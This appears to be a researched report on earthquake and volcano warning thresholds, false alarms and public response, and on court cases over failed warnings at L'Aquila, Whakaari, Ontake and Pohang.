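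In the simulation, the size and position of each rupture were available at once, and every correct alert arrived in time to prevent all the damage that acting could prevent. Real alerts prevent less damage, but delays strengthen the case for low thresholds. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found in *The limits of earthquake early warning* that users who accept alerts for weaker shaking also get longer warnings on average, because the system can send those alerts before the rupture grows larger.

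A threshold can also be too low. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, looked for thresholds that catch as many damaging earthquakes as possible while keeping most unnecessary alerts to places where people would still feel some shaking. People who feel shaking after an alert can at least tell that the earthquake was real.

ShakeAlert's low threshold for phone alerts means they can reach many people who feel no shaking. When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County, California, on 24 June 2026, well over a million people received alerts, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most people felt nothing. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026), Robert de Groot of USGS explained that the low threshold gives people near the epicentre more time. If a million people each lost a minute,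 the total was about 17,000 hours, which is a lot, though each person lost very little. De Groot regards such alerts as practice for a larger earthquake.

False alerts are rare enough for people to tolerate if they only have to drop to the floor. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* reports that if a place has two damaging earthquakes in a decade, a system with an excellent chance of catching both would probably give four false warnings in that time.

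Automatic responses can cost much more. Japan's false warning of October 2026 cut power to part of a high-speed railway. If a stop like that held ten trains with 1,000 passengers each for 20 minutes, the passengers would lose about 3,300 hours, worth roughly $100,000 at $30 an hour. That is the train operator's cost in the first table, and it is worth paying if one stop in 1,000 prevents a $100 million derailment. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, according to figures that Minson and colleagues cite, and it shortens the reactor's life. They conclude that early warning may not suit nuclear power plants.

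### What happens if people stop responding

The cost-loss rule assumes that a warning leads to action. Roulston and Smith drop that assumption and give each warning a compliance rate *q*, the chance that people act on it. The average cost of issuing a warning is then

*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*

If *q* is constant, the best threshold is still *C* ÷ *L*, though warnings save less. But if false alarms reduce *q*, a lower threshold makes every warning less effective. In their simplest model, *q* equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 1% persuades only one person in a hundred. If *C* is tiny compared with *L* and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold rises from nearly zero to 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%.

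That 58% threshold is close to the 60% that Britain's weather service was using for early warnings of severe weather in 2002. The model doesn't justify the same threshold for eruptions. When Roulston and Smith made high-probability forecasts rare, as they are for extreme events, and assumed that users strongly disliked false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5%. A forecaster who waits for 58% at a volcano where the forecast probability hardly ever exceeds 10% will almost never issue a warning.

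Much therefore depends on how quickly false alarms reduce compliance with warnings. Roulston and Smith call this effect poorly understood. It matters less where protection doesn't depend on people choosing to comply. An automatic train brake still works after a hundred false alerts unless the railway disconnects it, and closing a landing site keeps tourists off an island whether or not they believe the forecast.

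### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Some of the strongest evidence that false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings comes from research on US tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. This result is harder to dismiss than a survey finding because the study counted casualties instead of asking people what they would do. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

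Lim and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict whether its residents took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act.

Studies of flood and rain warnings in Japan also disagree. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, in the south-west, and found that those who thought more warnings were false were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or relieved when a flood didn't come. But the false alarm ratio people perceived was not significantly related to the actual ratio where they lived, so an agency could halve its false alarms without residents noticing. Staying at home may also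 lead people to remember more warnings as false, because that justifies their decision.

*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* studied 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, who were under a heavy rain warning during a 2023 tropical storm. It compared people who were similar except in how often they had thought earlier warnings were false. Perceiving more false alarms had no significant effect on any protective action, though a study of this size could have missed a modest effect.

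People may have to leave home or shelter for an hour after a tornado or flood warning, while responding to an earthquake alert takes less than a minute. Most places also have far fewer earthquake alerts, so people have less chance to get tired of them. Both differences suggest that false alarms would do less harm to earthquake alerts, but only surveys of people who have received the alerts can test that.

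### What people do when an earthquake alert sounds

In Japan, many people don't take cover even when the alert is correct. Nakayachi, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Residents' Reactions to Earthquake Early Warnings in Japan*, surveyed 299 people after an alert in the Gunma area in June 2018 and 450 after another off Chiba three weeks later. Most stayed still and braced themselves mentally. They considered the alert effective because it let them brace, and expected to do the same next time.

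The argument for low alert thresholds assumes that people protect themselves when they get an alert, so it is weaker if many don't. If only a quarter of recipients take cover, the alert prevents about a quarter of the injuries it could. High satisfaction scores aren't evidence that alerts keep people safe, because people can value an alert they did nothing about.

In *Great expectations for earthquake early warnings on the United States West Coast*, Bostrom, McBride and colleagues (2022) found widespread tolerance of errors. Some respondents wanted alerts at lower thresholds than scientists and the government had proposed. *The Effects of Earthquake Experience on Intentions to Respond*, a New Zealand study, considers how having been through an earthquake affects what people intend to do. Intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, because someone who says they would drop to the floor may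 stand still when the phone sounds, as most people did in Gunma and Chiba.

Google's survey has by far the largest sample. Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, reports that more than 1.5 million people answered a short survey attached to the alerts. Of these, 85% called the alert "very helpful", as did 79% of those who felt no shaking. The most common response to the loud alarm was to drop, cover and hold on, unlike in the Japanese surveys.

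The 79% is weaker evidence about false alarms than it seems. Nearly all of these people had received an alert for a real earthquake that was too weak or too far away for them to feel, since by Google's count its system hardly ever sends an alert when there is no earthquake. People may forgive an alert for a distant earthquake more readily than an alert for an earthquake that never happened, like the ones sent in Nevada in 2025 and Japan in 2026.

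The survey also leaves out the people most likely to be dissatisfied. Android had sent 790 million alerts by the time of the report, roughly 500 for every survey answer. Someone annoyed by an alert may dismiss it without answering, or turn the alerts off and never see another survey. The survey also misses people who should have received an alert but didn't, like most of those at risk in Türkiye in 2023, as well as anyone who died and people without an Android phone or a data connection.

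Missed and late alerts may damage trust as much as false ones. Stogaitis and colleagues found that timely alerts in the April 2025 Marmara earthquake substantially raised how useful people thought the system was and how much they would trust it in future. A high threshold reduces false alarms but also makes alerts later and rarer, so it could weaken some of the trust it is meant to protect.

Social media posts can show how people outside the survey reacted. After the Marmara earthquake, Mostafa Mousavi and colleagues used AI to extract and analyse social media reactions for a study in *Scientific Reports* (2026). In the Harvard EPS interview *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, Mousavi called the posts an independent source of evidence on what people thought of the alerts and what they did after receiving them. The study recommends clear, concise alerts that combine sound and visual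 information, and public education about what to do.

Social media can include people who received no alert, but people post when something dramatic happens. A video of an alarm followed by 20 seconds of calm and then violent shaking spreads more easily than one of someone ignoring their phone. Injured people and those who lost power or a connection post less. The study is independent of Google's survey, but Mousavi works for Google on the alert system.

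### Does it matter that a model made the warning?

People often can't tell whether an alert came from a learned model. If agencies start to tell them, experiments on other kinds of forecast suggest they could rely on the alerts either less or more. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

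The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. A first conspicuous false alarm would then damage trust in a model's warnings more than in an expert's. But the participants were making estimates and forecasts without time pressure or danger. Someone whose phone sounds an earthquake alarm has a few seconds to react and no human forecaster to turn to, so it may matter little whether the warning is attributed to a model. It could matter more for a volcano or landslide warning, when residents have hours to decide whether to leave. An agency could test this in an evacuation drill by sending messages that are identical except that half attribute the warning to a model and half to its scientists.

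A false alarm may be harder to explain when a machine-learning model caused it, because there may be no single faulty part to report when a model with thousands of parameters gives a wrong score. The West Coast respondents who tolerated errors also wanted quick explanations. Even with conventional software, the Japan Meteorological Agency took a month to announce that it had repaired the faults behind its October warning.

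## What were the L'Aquila scientists tried for, and what did the courts decide?

In October 2012 an Italian court convicted seven men of manslaughter over deaths in the earthquake that struck L'Aquila, in central Italy, on 6 April 2009. Prosecutors alleged that the men had assessed the danger carelessly and falsely reassured residents, some of whom then stayed indoors and died. They did not accuse the men of failing to predict the earthquake. Higher courts cleared six of the seven but upheld the conviction of the other, with a shorter sentence. He was a civil protection official who had said on television that there was no danger.

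### From the first tremors to the earthquake

Small earthquakes began around L'Aquila in December 2008. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was measuring radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and announced that a strong earthquake was near. Seismologists considered the method unsound, but the prediction added to residents' alarm.

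On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 earthquake shook the city. The regional civil protection office declared the same day that it expected no further shocks, although it had no better basis for this prediction than Giuliani had for his. Guido Bertolaso, who headed the national Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for the next day. Its stated purpose was to give residents all the information scientists had. In an intercepted phone call quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, Bertolaso described the meeting to a regional official as a media operation that would silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries.

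The seven who later stood trial all attended:

- Franco Barberi, a volcanologist and acting president of the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisory body on disasters
- Enzo Boschi, president of INGV
- Giulio Selvaggi, director of the National Earthquake Centre
- Claudio Eva, a geophysicist at the University of Genoa
- Gian Michele Calvi, who directed an earthquake engineering centre in Pavia
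- Mauro Dolce, head of the Civil Protection Department's seismic risk office
- Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head

According to Eos, their main conclusion was that a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be excluded.

De Bernardinis had recorded a television interview before the meeting, and it aired afterwards. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports the interview's central claim, that scientists saw no danger because of "an ongoing discharge of energy". This claim was wrong because a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, so the tremors had released a negligible share of the energy of a large earthquake. A tremor also slightly raises the short-term chance of a larger one.

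Many families in L'Aquila had a tradition of going outside after a strong shock in case a worse one followed. On the night of 5 April, shocks hit at 22:48 and 00:39, neither larger than the one on 30 March, and many people stayed indoors. At 03:32 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down buildings across the city, killing 309 people and injuring about 1,600.

### What the charge alleged

Prosecutors charged the seven with jointly committing negligent manslaughter and negligent injury, according to the trial court's written reasons (Tribunale di L'Aquila, *Motivazione*, 2012). They alleged that the seven had made an "approximate, generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and had given the authorities and the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information. The prosecution claimed that this conduct alone had induced particular people to stay at home despite months of tremors.

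The charge lists 37 of the 309 people killed in the earthquake and five people who were injured, with the address of each collapsed building. By the appeal, the case concerned 29 deaths, the number most reports give.

Some of the confusion about the charge comes from the Italian word *previsione*, which can mean either a prediction or a forecast. A 1992 law made the *previsione* of risks one of the tasks of civil protection, defining it as identifying probable risk scenarios and, "where possible", giving advance notice of events. The prosecution could therefore accuse the experts of neglecting *previsione* without claiming that anyone could have predicted the date of the earthquake.

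Some of the alleged faults don't seem to be faults. The charge treats the experts' statements that earthquakes cannot be predicted and that no prediction has a scientific basis as opposites, but they mean the same thing. Other statements were weaker. The experts saw no reason to treat a sequence of small shocks as a precursor of a strong one, and Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that they concluded the tremors did not increase the risk of a major earthquake. Such tremors are not a reliable sign that a large earthquake is coming, but a probability forecast for the sequence would have shown a higher chance than usual, though still a small one.

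### The 2012 conviction

Judge Marco Billi heard the case over 31 sessions and on 22 October 2012 sentenced each defendant to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. In his 943-page explanation of the verdict, Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the date, place or magnitude of the earthquake. But the civil protection law also required the experts to analyse risk, and he found that they had done so superficially. Blitz Quotidiano quotes him as concluding that lives could have been saved.

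Billi also faulted the experts for ignoring a 1995 paper that, according to Science Chronicle's *L'Aquila's bizarre verdict reversed*, described a major earthquake at L'Aquila as certain by 2015. Even if the earthquake was bound to come in the remaining six years or so, and every week was equally likely, the chance in any one week was about 1 in 300. That is a strong reason to reinforce buildings, but the experts couldn't have used it to judge whether the tremors of that March were more dangerous than others.

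Billi treated the seven experts as one body when he assessed their duty. He held each responsible for what the group had said and assumed that all of them knew as much as the best informed. He did not appoint independent experts to establish what the meeting could have learned from seismology, and the jurist Cecilia Valbonesi described the result as a trial of science without science.

The hardest legal problem was causation, because the link between the statements and the deaths ran through the victims' minds. An official statement reassured someone, that person stayed indoors, and the building fell. Italian lawyers call this psychological causation. Crispi sets out the questions about each victim:

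- Did the victim find the statements reassuring?
- Was that decisive in keeping the victim indoors?
- If the victim had gone out, would they still have been outside at 03:32?

The last question was demanding, since almost three hours passed between the second shock and the earthquake.

Italian courts also require a general rule that connects cause and effect. The prosecution's anthropologist offered the theory of social representations, which holds that information from institutions shapes how groups behave, especially when it carries the authority of science. Billi accepted this as a scientific law and added that common experience would lead to the same result.

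Galluccio (2014), in *Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale*, criticised this step because the anthropologist had worked from the testimony of the victims' relatives and friends, and the court used the same testimony to rule out other explanations. The flaw is similar to testing an eruption model on the eruptions used to tune it.

The defence argued that adults who decide to stay at home make a free choice, which breaks the chain of causation. Billi replied that the choice wasn't free because it was based on incomplete and untrue information. But a true statement can keep people indoors just as effectively as a false one, so a statement's accuracy matters to whether the speaker was at fault, not to whether the statement caused people to stay.

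### The 2014 appeal

On 10 November 2014, after a month of hearings, three appeal judges in L'Aquila acquitted Barberi, Boschi, Selvaggi, Eva, Calvi and Dolce. They convicted De Bernardinis over 13 deaths, acquitted him over the other 16, and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Some early reports wrongly stated that all seven had been acquitted, including ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014). Mackinnon's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014) also opened by saying that seven had been cleared, but then explained that the judges had found no crime by six of them.

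The appeal judges held that the 31 March meeting was not legally a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, because only four of the seven men were members and the quorum was ten. The judges therefore examined what each man had said instead of holding them all responsible for everything.

The judges also found that the 1992 law was too general to tell a scientist how to carry out an assessment. A court could convict only for ordinary carelessness, and had to judge that against the scientific knowledge of the time. They found no evidence that a different assessment had been possible, and nothing reassuring in the scientists' opinions on whether earthquakes could be predicted in the short term.

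The scientists also had no duty to inform the public. Their invitation to the meeting hadn't mentioned communication, and they regarded the Civil Protection Department as their audience. One gave television interviews, but said only that nobody could predict earthquakes. No witness named those interviews as a reason for staying indoors.

De Bernardinis had spoken to the public about seismology in an interview, although he was not an expert and had not yet heard from those who were. At the press conference after the meeting, he did not correct the interview and said that nobody expected a stronger shock for the time being. The judges held that he should have consulted the experts and then published their opinion, and that he should have foreseen that residents would take the interview as the commission's view and give up their precautions.

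On causation, the appeal judges rejected the theory of social representations because nobody had validated it scientifically. They asked whether anyone could test it, whether it had a known error rate and whether other experts had reviewed it. They relied instead on a generalisation from everyday experience, that people tend to trust what the authorities tell them about a danger when science appears to support it. For each victim, they then looked for proof that the person used to go outside after tremors, had heard De Bernardinis's words, and had changed their behaviour as a result. This is why one interview could be a cause of some deaths and not others.

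### The Court of Cassation

Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, rules on points of law and doesn't rehear the evidence. According to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, it rejected all the appeals by the prosecution and the victims' families on 20 November 2015, which made the six acquittals final. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

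In their reasons, filed in March 2016, the judges accepted that courts may infer psychological causation from common experience, as long as they verify it in each case. They refused to convict on the presumption alone that a dangerous statement must have influenced people.

They also moved away from an earlier ruling on the 1998 landslides at Sarno, in southern Italy, under which officials were expected to plan for the most destructive event imaginable. The jurist Domenico Notaro, in a round table by Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, welcomed the change but doubted that it went far enough, because the court still counted an event as foreseeable if it was merely possible.

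| | Trial court, 2012 | Court of Appeal, 2014 | Court of Cassation, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experts | Six years each | Acquitted | Acquittals upheld |
| De Bernardinis | Six years | Two years, suspended, for 13 of 29 deaths | Conviction upheld |
| Link between statement and death | Sociological theory, with common experience as a fallback | Common experience, checked for each victim | Same as the appeal court |
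| Duty of the advisers | Thorough risk analysis and accurate public information, as a group | A scientifically sound opinion, each for their own part | Same as the appeal court |
| Responsible for informing the public | All seven | The official who reassured residents | Same as the appeal court |

Crispi objects that the appeal judges never properly showed that De Bernardinis could have foreseen the deaths. They showed only that he could have foreseen that people would be reassured, and then argued that nobody could rule out a strong earthquake. By that standard, almost any disaster would be foreseeable. This is a serious objection to a manslaughter conviction, because Italian law requires the harm itself to be foreseeable. It does less to defend the interview, in which De Bernardinis claimed to know that there was no danger. Nobody could have known that, and the people most likely to act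 on his claim were those who would otherwise have gone outside.

It is also uncertain what would have happened if De Bernardinis had told residents exactly what the experts concluded. Some might have heard "unlikely" and stayed indoors anyway. The court relied on the 13 victims' past habits, which are reasonable evidence, but nobody can know what each of them would have done that night.

### Advice and decision

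Under the final rulings, responsibility depends on what a person did, not on their job title. An adviser must give the authorities an opinion that is sound by the standards of the time. An official decides how to act on that opinion and what to tell the public, and is responsible for both. Dolce and De Bernardinis both worked for the Civil Protection Department, but Dolce gave a technical opinion in the meeting and the courts cleared him.

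At L'Aquila the two roles were mixed before the meeting began. Bertolaso had already settled on a reassuring message, and De Bernardinis had attributed one to scientists. The public heard the experts' opinion either after that message or mixed up with it, so it could hardly influence what officials told residents.

Separating the roles of scientist and politician means scientists don't have to answer for a politician's words, but it can leave nobody responsible for correcting a false account of the science. Barberi sat at the press conference where De Bernardinis did not correct the interview, though Barberi may not have known what was in it. Romolo Como, the attorney general who led the prosecution on appeal, told Eos that blaming only De Bernardinis and his department was "simplistic". Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the appeal verdict appropriate and the scientists' analysis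 technically correct, but she told Physics World that seismologists should take responsibility for how others communicate their information.

The division also depends on the adviser being able to explain the opinion to the official who has to act on it, which is harder when the opinion comes from a machine-learning model.

### The families' case and the scientists' case

The victims' families complained that the state had called in its most prestigious scientists to calm people, and that the calming message led some residents to give up a precaution they already had. That precaution meant an uncomfortable night, and it worked whether or not anyone knew what was coming. Under the cost-loss rule, so small a burden can be worth bearing even when the danger is very unlikely. The families therefore didn't need to argue that anyone could have predicted the earthquake.

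Relatives in the courtroom shouted "Shame!" when the appeal judges read the verdict, and some people outside said that the state had acquitted itself. The suspicion had some basis, because 53 of the 68 civil parties, which included the city, had also claimed damages from the Prime Minister's office, so the state stood to pay if the convictions held. Blitz Quotidiano reports that the state's lawyers asked the appeal court to acquit the scientific experts. But the judges' reasons rest on what each expert said and what seismologists knew, so the state's interest in the outcome doesn't make the acquittals wrong.

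The scientists argued that their opinion was correct, that they weren't responsible for De Bernardinis's interview, and that nobody had proved a link between the meeting and what residents did. Selvaggi told the appeal court that he had shown the meeting a hazard map with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard. He argued that only such maps can protect people, because they show where to build strongly. Nine of the 37 people named in the charge died in a single apartment block, which supports the view that weak buildings were the main danger. But a hazard map couldn't help people who were already living in weak buildings that week.

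Many scientists feared that the case would silence experts. The American Association for the Advancement of Science warned of a "chilling effect", as Oskin reports in *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. The seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that the possibility of prosecution would discourage honest opinion. *The L Aquila Verdict*, an opinion piece that Scientific American published after the first verdict, countered that the convictions were about poor communication of risk, not science.

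Both sides had a point in 2012, because there had been a communication failure, but most of the people Billi convicted for it had no part in it. The final rulings remove much of the legal risk for advisers who state uncertainty honestly. The proceedings themselves still have a deterrent effect, since they lasted more than four years from the indictment in May 2011 to the last ruling.

The case also gives officials a reason to lean towards warning. De Bernardinis was convicted for wrongly reassuring people, while the regional office's mistaken statement of 30 March led to no conviction. An official who wants to avoid prosecution could conclude that it is safest to warn often or say nothing, and neither helps residents decide whether to sleep outside.

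### What changed afterwards

After the earthquake, Bertolaso's department set up an international commission of seismologists, chaired by Thomas Jordan of the University of Southern California and including Ian Main. Its full report, published in 2011, found that no known precursor, including radon, could reliably predict large earthquakes. It recommended that authorities regularly give the public reliable information about short-term earthquake probabilities, even when the probabilities are low, and decide in advance which measures to take when the probability passes a given threshold. An agency that follows this advice can publish a probability when tremors begin instead of choosing between an alarm and an all-clear.

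The Italian government reorganised the Major Risks Commission by decree in October 2011. Its new president, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned a year later in protest at the convictions. The commission still advises the Civil Protection Department, which is responsible for warnings. The guidelines and the reorganisation both came before the first verdict, so neither was a response to a court ruling.

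In November 2015, less than three weeks before the Court of Cassation ruled, ten senators introduced a bill in the Senate for a parliamentary inquiry into the commission's role at L'Aquila (Pezzopane, Albano and colleagues, 2015, *Istituzione di una Commissione parlamentare di inchiesta sul sisma*).

### Bertolaso and the civil courts

Bertolaso stood trial separately for manslaughter. Prosecutors twice asked to drop the case, but the families objected, and the attorney general's office took it over and requested three years in prison. The court acquitted him on 30 September 2016. AGI (2016) reports that the judge found nothing criminal in the phone call about the media operation. Bertolaso had planned the reassurance, but it was the deputy who delivered it who was convicted. That difference is consistent with the appeal court's approach, which depended on the words residents had heard, but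 the families could easily think the state had let the more senior man off.

The 2012 verdict had awarded the families provisional damages. After the acquittals, the Civil Protection Department demanded the money back in spring 2015, giving the families 30 days to repay it with interest and legal costs. The appeal to the Court of Cassation was still pending at the time, according to Blitz Quotidiano.

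In later civil cases, judges considered the victims' own conduct. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022) reports a ruling that put 30% of the blame on the victims. In a case over seven students who died in a building on Via Gabriele D'Annunzio, a court cleared the Prime Minister's office in 2022, and the appeal court upheld that ruling in July 2024. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that the judges called the students' decision to stay in the building "incautious" and ordered their families to pay the legal costs.

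These rulings are hard to reconcile with the criminal case. The criminal courts blamed an official's false reassurance for 13 people staying indoors that night, while the civil courts blamed the seven students' own carelessness. Both conclusions can be legally correct, because the evidence about what each person heard and usually did was different. But the criminal courts had accepted that seismologists could not say whether the tremors would lead to a large earthquake, and the civil courts then faulted students for not treating the same tremors as a warning.

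## Who else has had to answer for a failed or false warning?

Courts in New Zealand, Japan and South Korea have examined three more disasters in which people might have had better warning. They have convicted a volcano-monitoring agency and several tour companies of safety offences, but have not punished anyone in a final ruling for the content of a warning or for failing to issue one. The operators behind the false and missed earthquake alerts of 2023 to 2026 have answered mainly to politicians, journalists and the public. Some explained within weeks what had gone wrong, while Google took more than two years.

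### The Whakaari prosecutions

WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, charged 13 parties after the Whakaari eruption of 9 December 2019, which killed 22 people and seriously injured the other 25 on the island. RNZ (2022) lists them as Whakaari Management Limited, the company through which the Buttle family licensed tours; its directors, Andrew, James and Peter Buttle; GNS Science; the National Emergency Management Agency; and seven tourism and flight companies.

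WorkSafe prosecuted under the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. For the more serious offence, it had to prove that a failure had exposed people to a risk of death or serious injury. It did not have to link any particular death to a particular decision, which was the hardest step in the L'Aquila case.

GNS Science initially faced two charges, and the court dismissed the main one. The other concerned the helicopter pilots who flew the agency's scientists to the island. In May 2023, eight weeks before the trial, GNS Science pleaded guilty to a reduced charge of failing to consult and co-ordinate with the helicopter operators between April 2016 and 4 December 2019, the date of its last trip. GNS Science's *Whakaari Update* says that the charge was unrelated to the events of 9 December and did not allege that the pilots had faced a risk of death or serious injury.

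Judge Evangelos Thomas set out the facts in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited* (2024). Before each trip, the agency's scientists estimated the risk and, if necessary, marked areas that staff could not enter. These assessments went far beyond the alert levels and bulletins that the public received. But the agency had no formal process for giving them to the pilots, who had to wait on the island in case the scientists needed to escape. Scientists and pilots talked before or during trips, in what they called tailgate meetings, and some pilots were probably fully informed there. Nobody kept records, so the court could not tell how often pilots were not. After a near miss in Tongariro National Park in 2012, consultants had recommended that the agency assess the risk to its contracted pilots, but it did not think Whakaari needed separate assessments. It made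 25 such trips in 2019.

Judge Thomas started from a fine of NZ$90,000, took off 20% for the guilty plea and 20% for the agency's good record and co-operation, and arrived at NZ$54,000. GNS Science pointed out that a fine would come out of the budget for its public work. The judge replied that the public interest in holding every organisation to account outweighed that. GNS Science admitted failing to pass on a risk estimate. It did not admit that its alert level or forecast had been wrong, and the charge did not require it to.

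The owners' company went to trial from July to September 2023. In *WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited* (2023), Judge Thomas convicted it of breaching the duty of someone who manages or controls a workplace, and dismissed an alternative charge. In March 2024 he fined the company NZ$1,045,000 and ordered it to pay NZ$4.88 million to the victims. He sentenced four tour operators at the same hearing. WorkSafe's case against the owners rested entirely on the company's failure to obtain a risk assessment for the business of licensing tours on an active volcano.

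The High Court quashed the conviction in February 2025. Its own summary of the ruling, the High Court of New Zealand's *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2025), takes the appeal in three steps:

- **Did the company have the duty?** No. Parliament meant the duty for those who can actively manage or control a workplace in practice. The tours crossed bare land, so there was nothing to manage except access and the tours themselves, and the licences gave the company no power to direct what happened day to day. The court also thought it wrong to infer a duty from the safety conditions in the licences, because an owner who imposed no conditions would then escape.
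- **If it had the duty, did it breach it?** No. The company could reasonably rely on Emergency Management Bay of Plenty, the regional body that had the job of informing the public about the risks and deciding on restrictions. It could also rely on the official approval of the main tour operator. That approval had serious deficiencies, but the company did not know of them.
- **If it had breached the duty, would that have exposed people to risk?** Yes. With risk information from GNS Science, the company would have understood that the danger was rising before 9 December, and could have reconsidered the tours.

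The second step is awkward for the regulator, WorkSafe, because it did not include Emergency Management Bay of Plenty among the 13 parties it charged. The court also found that after an earlier eruption in 2016, the relevant government agencies, including WorkSafe, had considered the existing arrangements adequate. The third step concerns the omission that GNS Science had admitted in the pilots' case. The agency had no formal process for sharing its internal assessments with anyone outside it, although they were the information most likely to have changed someone's mind about the tours.

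According to Akoorie, WorkSafe said after the ruling that it was considering whether to seek an appeal and that six other convictions stood. Those convicted were GNS Science, the four tour operators and Inflite, a scenic flight company that pleaded guilty in 2022 and paid a fine of NZ$227,500.

### Ontake and the alert level

On 10 September 2014 the Japan Meteorological Agency recorded 52 volcanic earthquakes at Ontake, and 85 the next day. The agency's criteria listed 50 a day as a sign for raising the volcano alert from level 1 to level 2, which would have warned people away from the crater. Its staff kept the alert at level 1. The volcano erupted on 27 September, during the hiking season, leaving 58 people dead and five missing.

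Injured hikers and the families of the dead sued the state over the alert level. They also sued Nagano Prefecture, which had left two seismometers out of order, one of them at the summit. The 32 plaintiffs claimed 376 million yen, according to Jiji Press. In July 2022 the Matsumoto branch of the Nagano District Court found that the agency's staff had neglected their duty of care by keeping the level at 1 without sufficiently considering the data. The court still ruled against the plaintiffs, holding that even if the staff had raised the level, the authorities would not have restricted access in time to save anyone.

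The latest ruling, by the Tokyo High Court on 21 October 2024, went further against the plaintiffs and found no breach of duty. Under the test the judges applied, as Japan's Justice Ministry summarises it, a decision on the alert level is unlawful only if, given the volcanology of the time, it went beyond the permitted limits and was markedly unreasonable. The full judgment is on the Courts of Japan website.

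The plaintiffs argued that the criteria left staff no choice once the count reached 50. The judges pointed to a note beside the criteria that described them as a guide for staff to weigh alongside other data. The agency deleted the note after the eruption, but the judges held that a change made with hindsight could not alter what the criteria had meant in 2014.

They then went through the evidence available before the eruption:

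- Before the previous eruption, in 2007, the daily count had reached 164, and in 1988 and 1992 it had passed 50 without any eruption.
- There had been only five low-frequency earthquakes in September 2014, and no volcanic tremor until the day of the eruption.
- On 25 September a participant in the agency's weekly review said that the mountain might be swelling slightly. Two positioning stations had moved 7 mm away from the summit, but the nearest one had moved only 2 mm, and one of the two had moved 6 mm in the same weeks of 2013.
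- On 17 September staff had emailed outside professors to say that they did not plan to raise the level without further changes. None objected. One later testified to having felt uneasy about the email without knowing enough to argue against it.

The professor's silence is weak evidence of agreement. The earthquake counts are stronger evidence, but they support more than one conclusion. Staff knew of three earlier episodes of 50 or more earthquakes a day, one of which ended in an eruption. Three cases are too few to establish a probability, and the 2007 eruption came more than two months after the peak. Under the cost-loss rule, a chance anywhere near one in three would still easily justify keeping hikers off a crater. The High Court, however, asked only whether this decision was indefensible, and a decision can be defensible even if another would have been better.

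The judges also departed from the cost-loss rule on whether the number of people at risk should affect the alert level. Under the rule, more people at risk means acting at a lower probability of eruption. The plaintiffs said that staff should have taken account of how many hikers were on the mountain. The court replied that alert levels already assume that people may be near the crater, so the number hardly matters, and the level should depend on how likely an eruption is.

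The claim against the prefecture failed in both courts, because the judges found that it owed hikers no duty to maintain the seismometers.

### An earthquake that drilling set off

A magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck Pohang, South Korea, on 15 November 2017, and in 2019 a government-led panel concluded that a geothermal power project had triggered it. The project had injected water underground at high pressure, which had already caused smaller earthquakes, including one of magnitude 3.1 seven months before the main one. Residents and prosecutors wanted to know why those in charge had not prevented the larger earthquake.

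Nobody has been convicted so far. In July 2026 the Pohang branch of the Daegu District Court acquitted all five defendants, who were connected with the project. Newspim reported that the city promised to keep pursuing compensation for residents regardless. Prosecutors appealed within days. 이 (2026) reports in *‘포항촉발지진 관계자 5명 무죄' 불복한 검찰* that the court accepted that the water injection triggered the earthquake but not that the defendants had breached a duty of care, and that the prosecutors call this a mistake of both fact and law.

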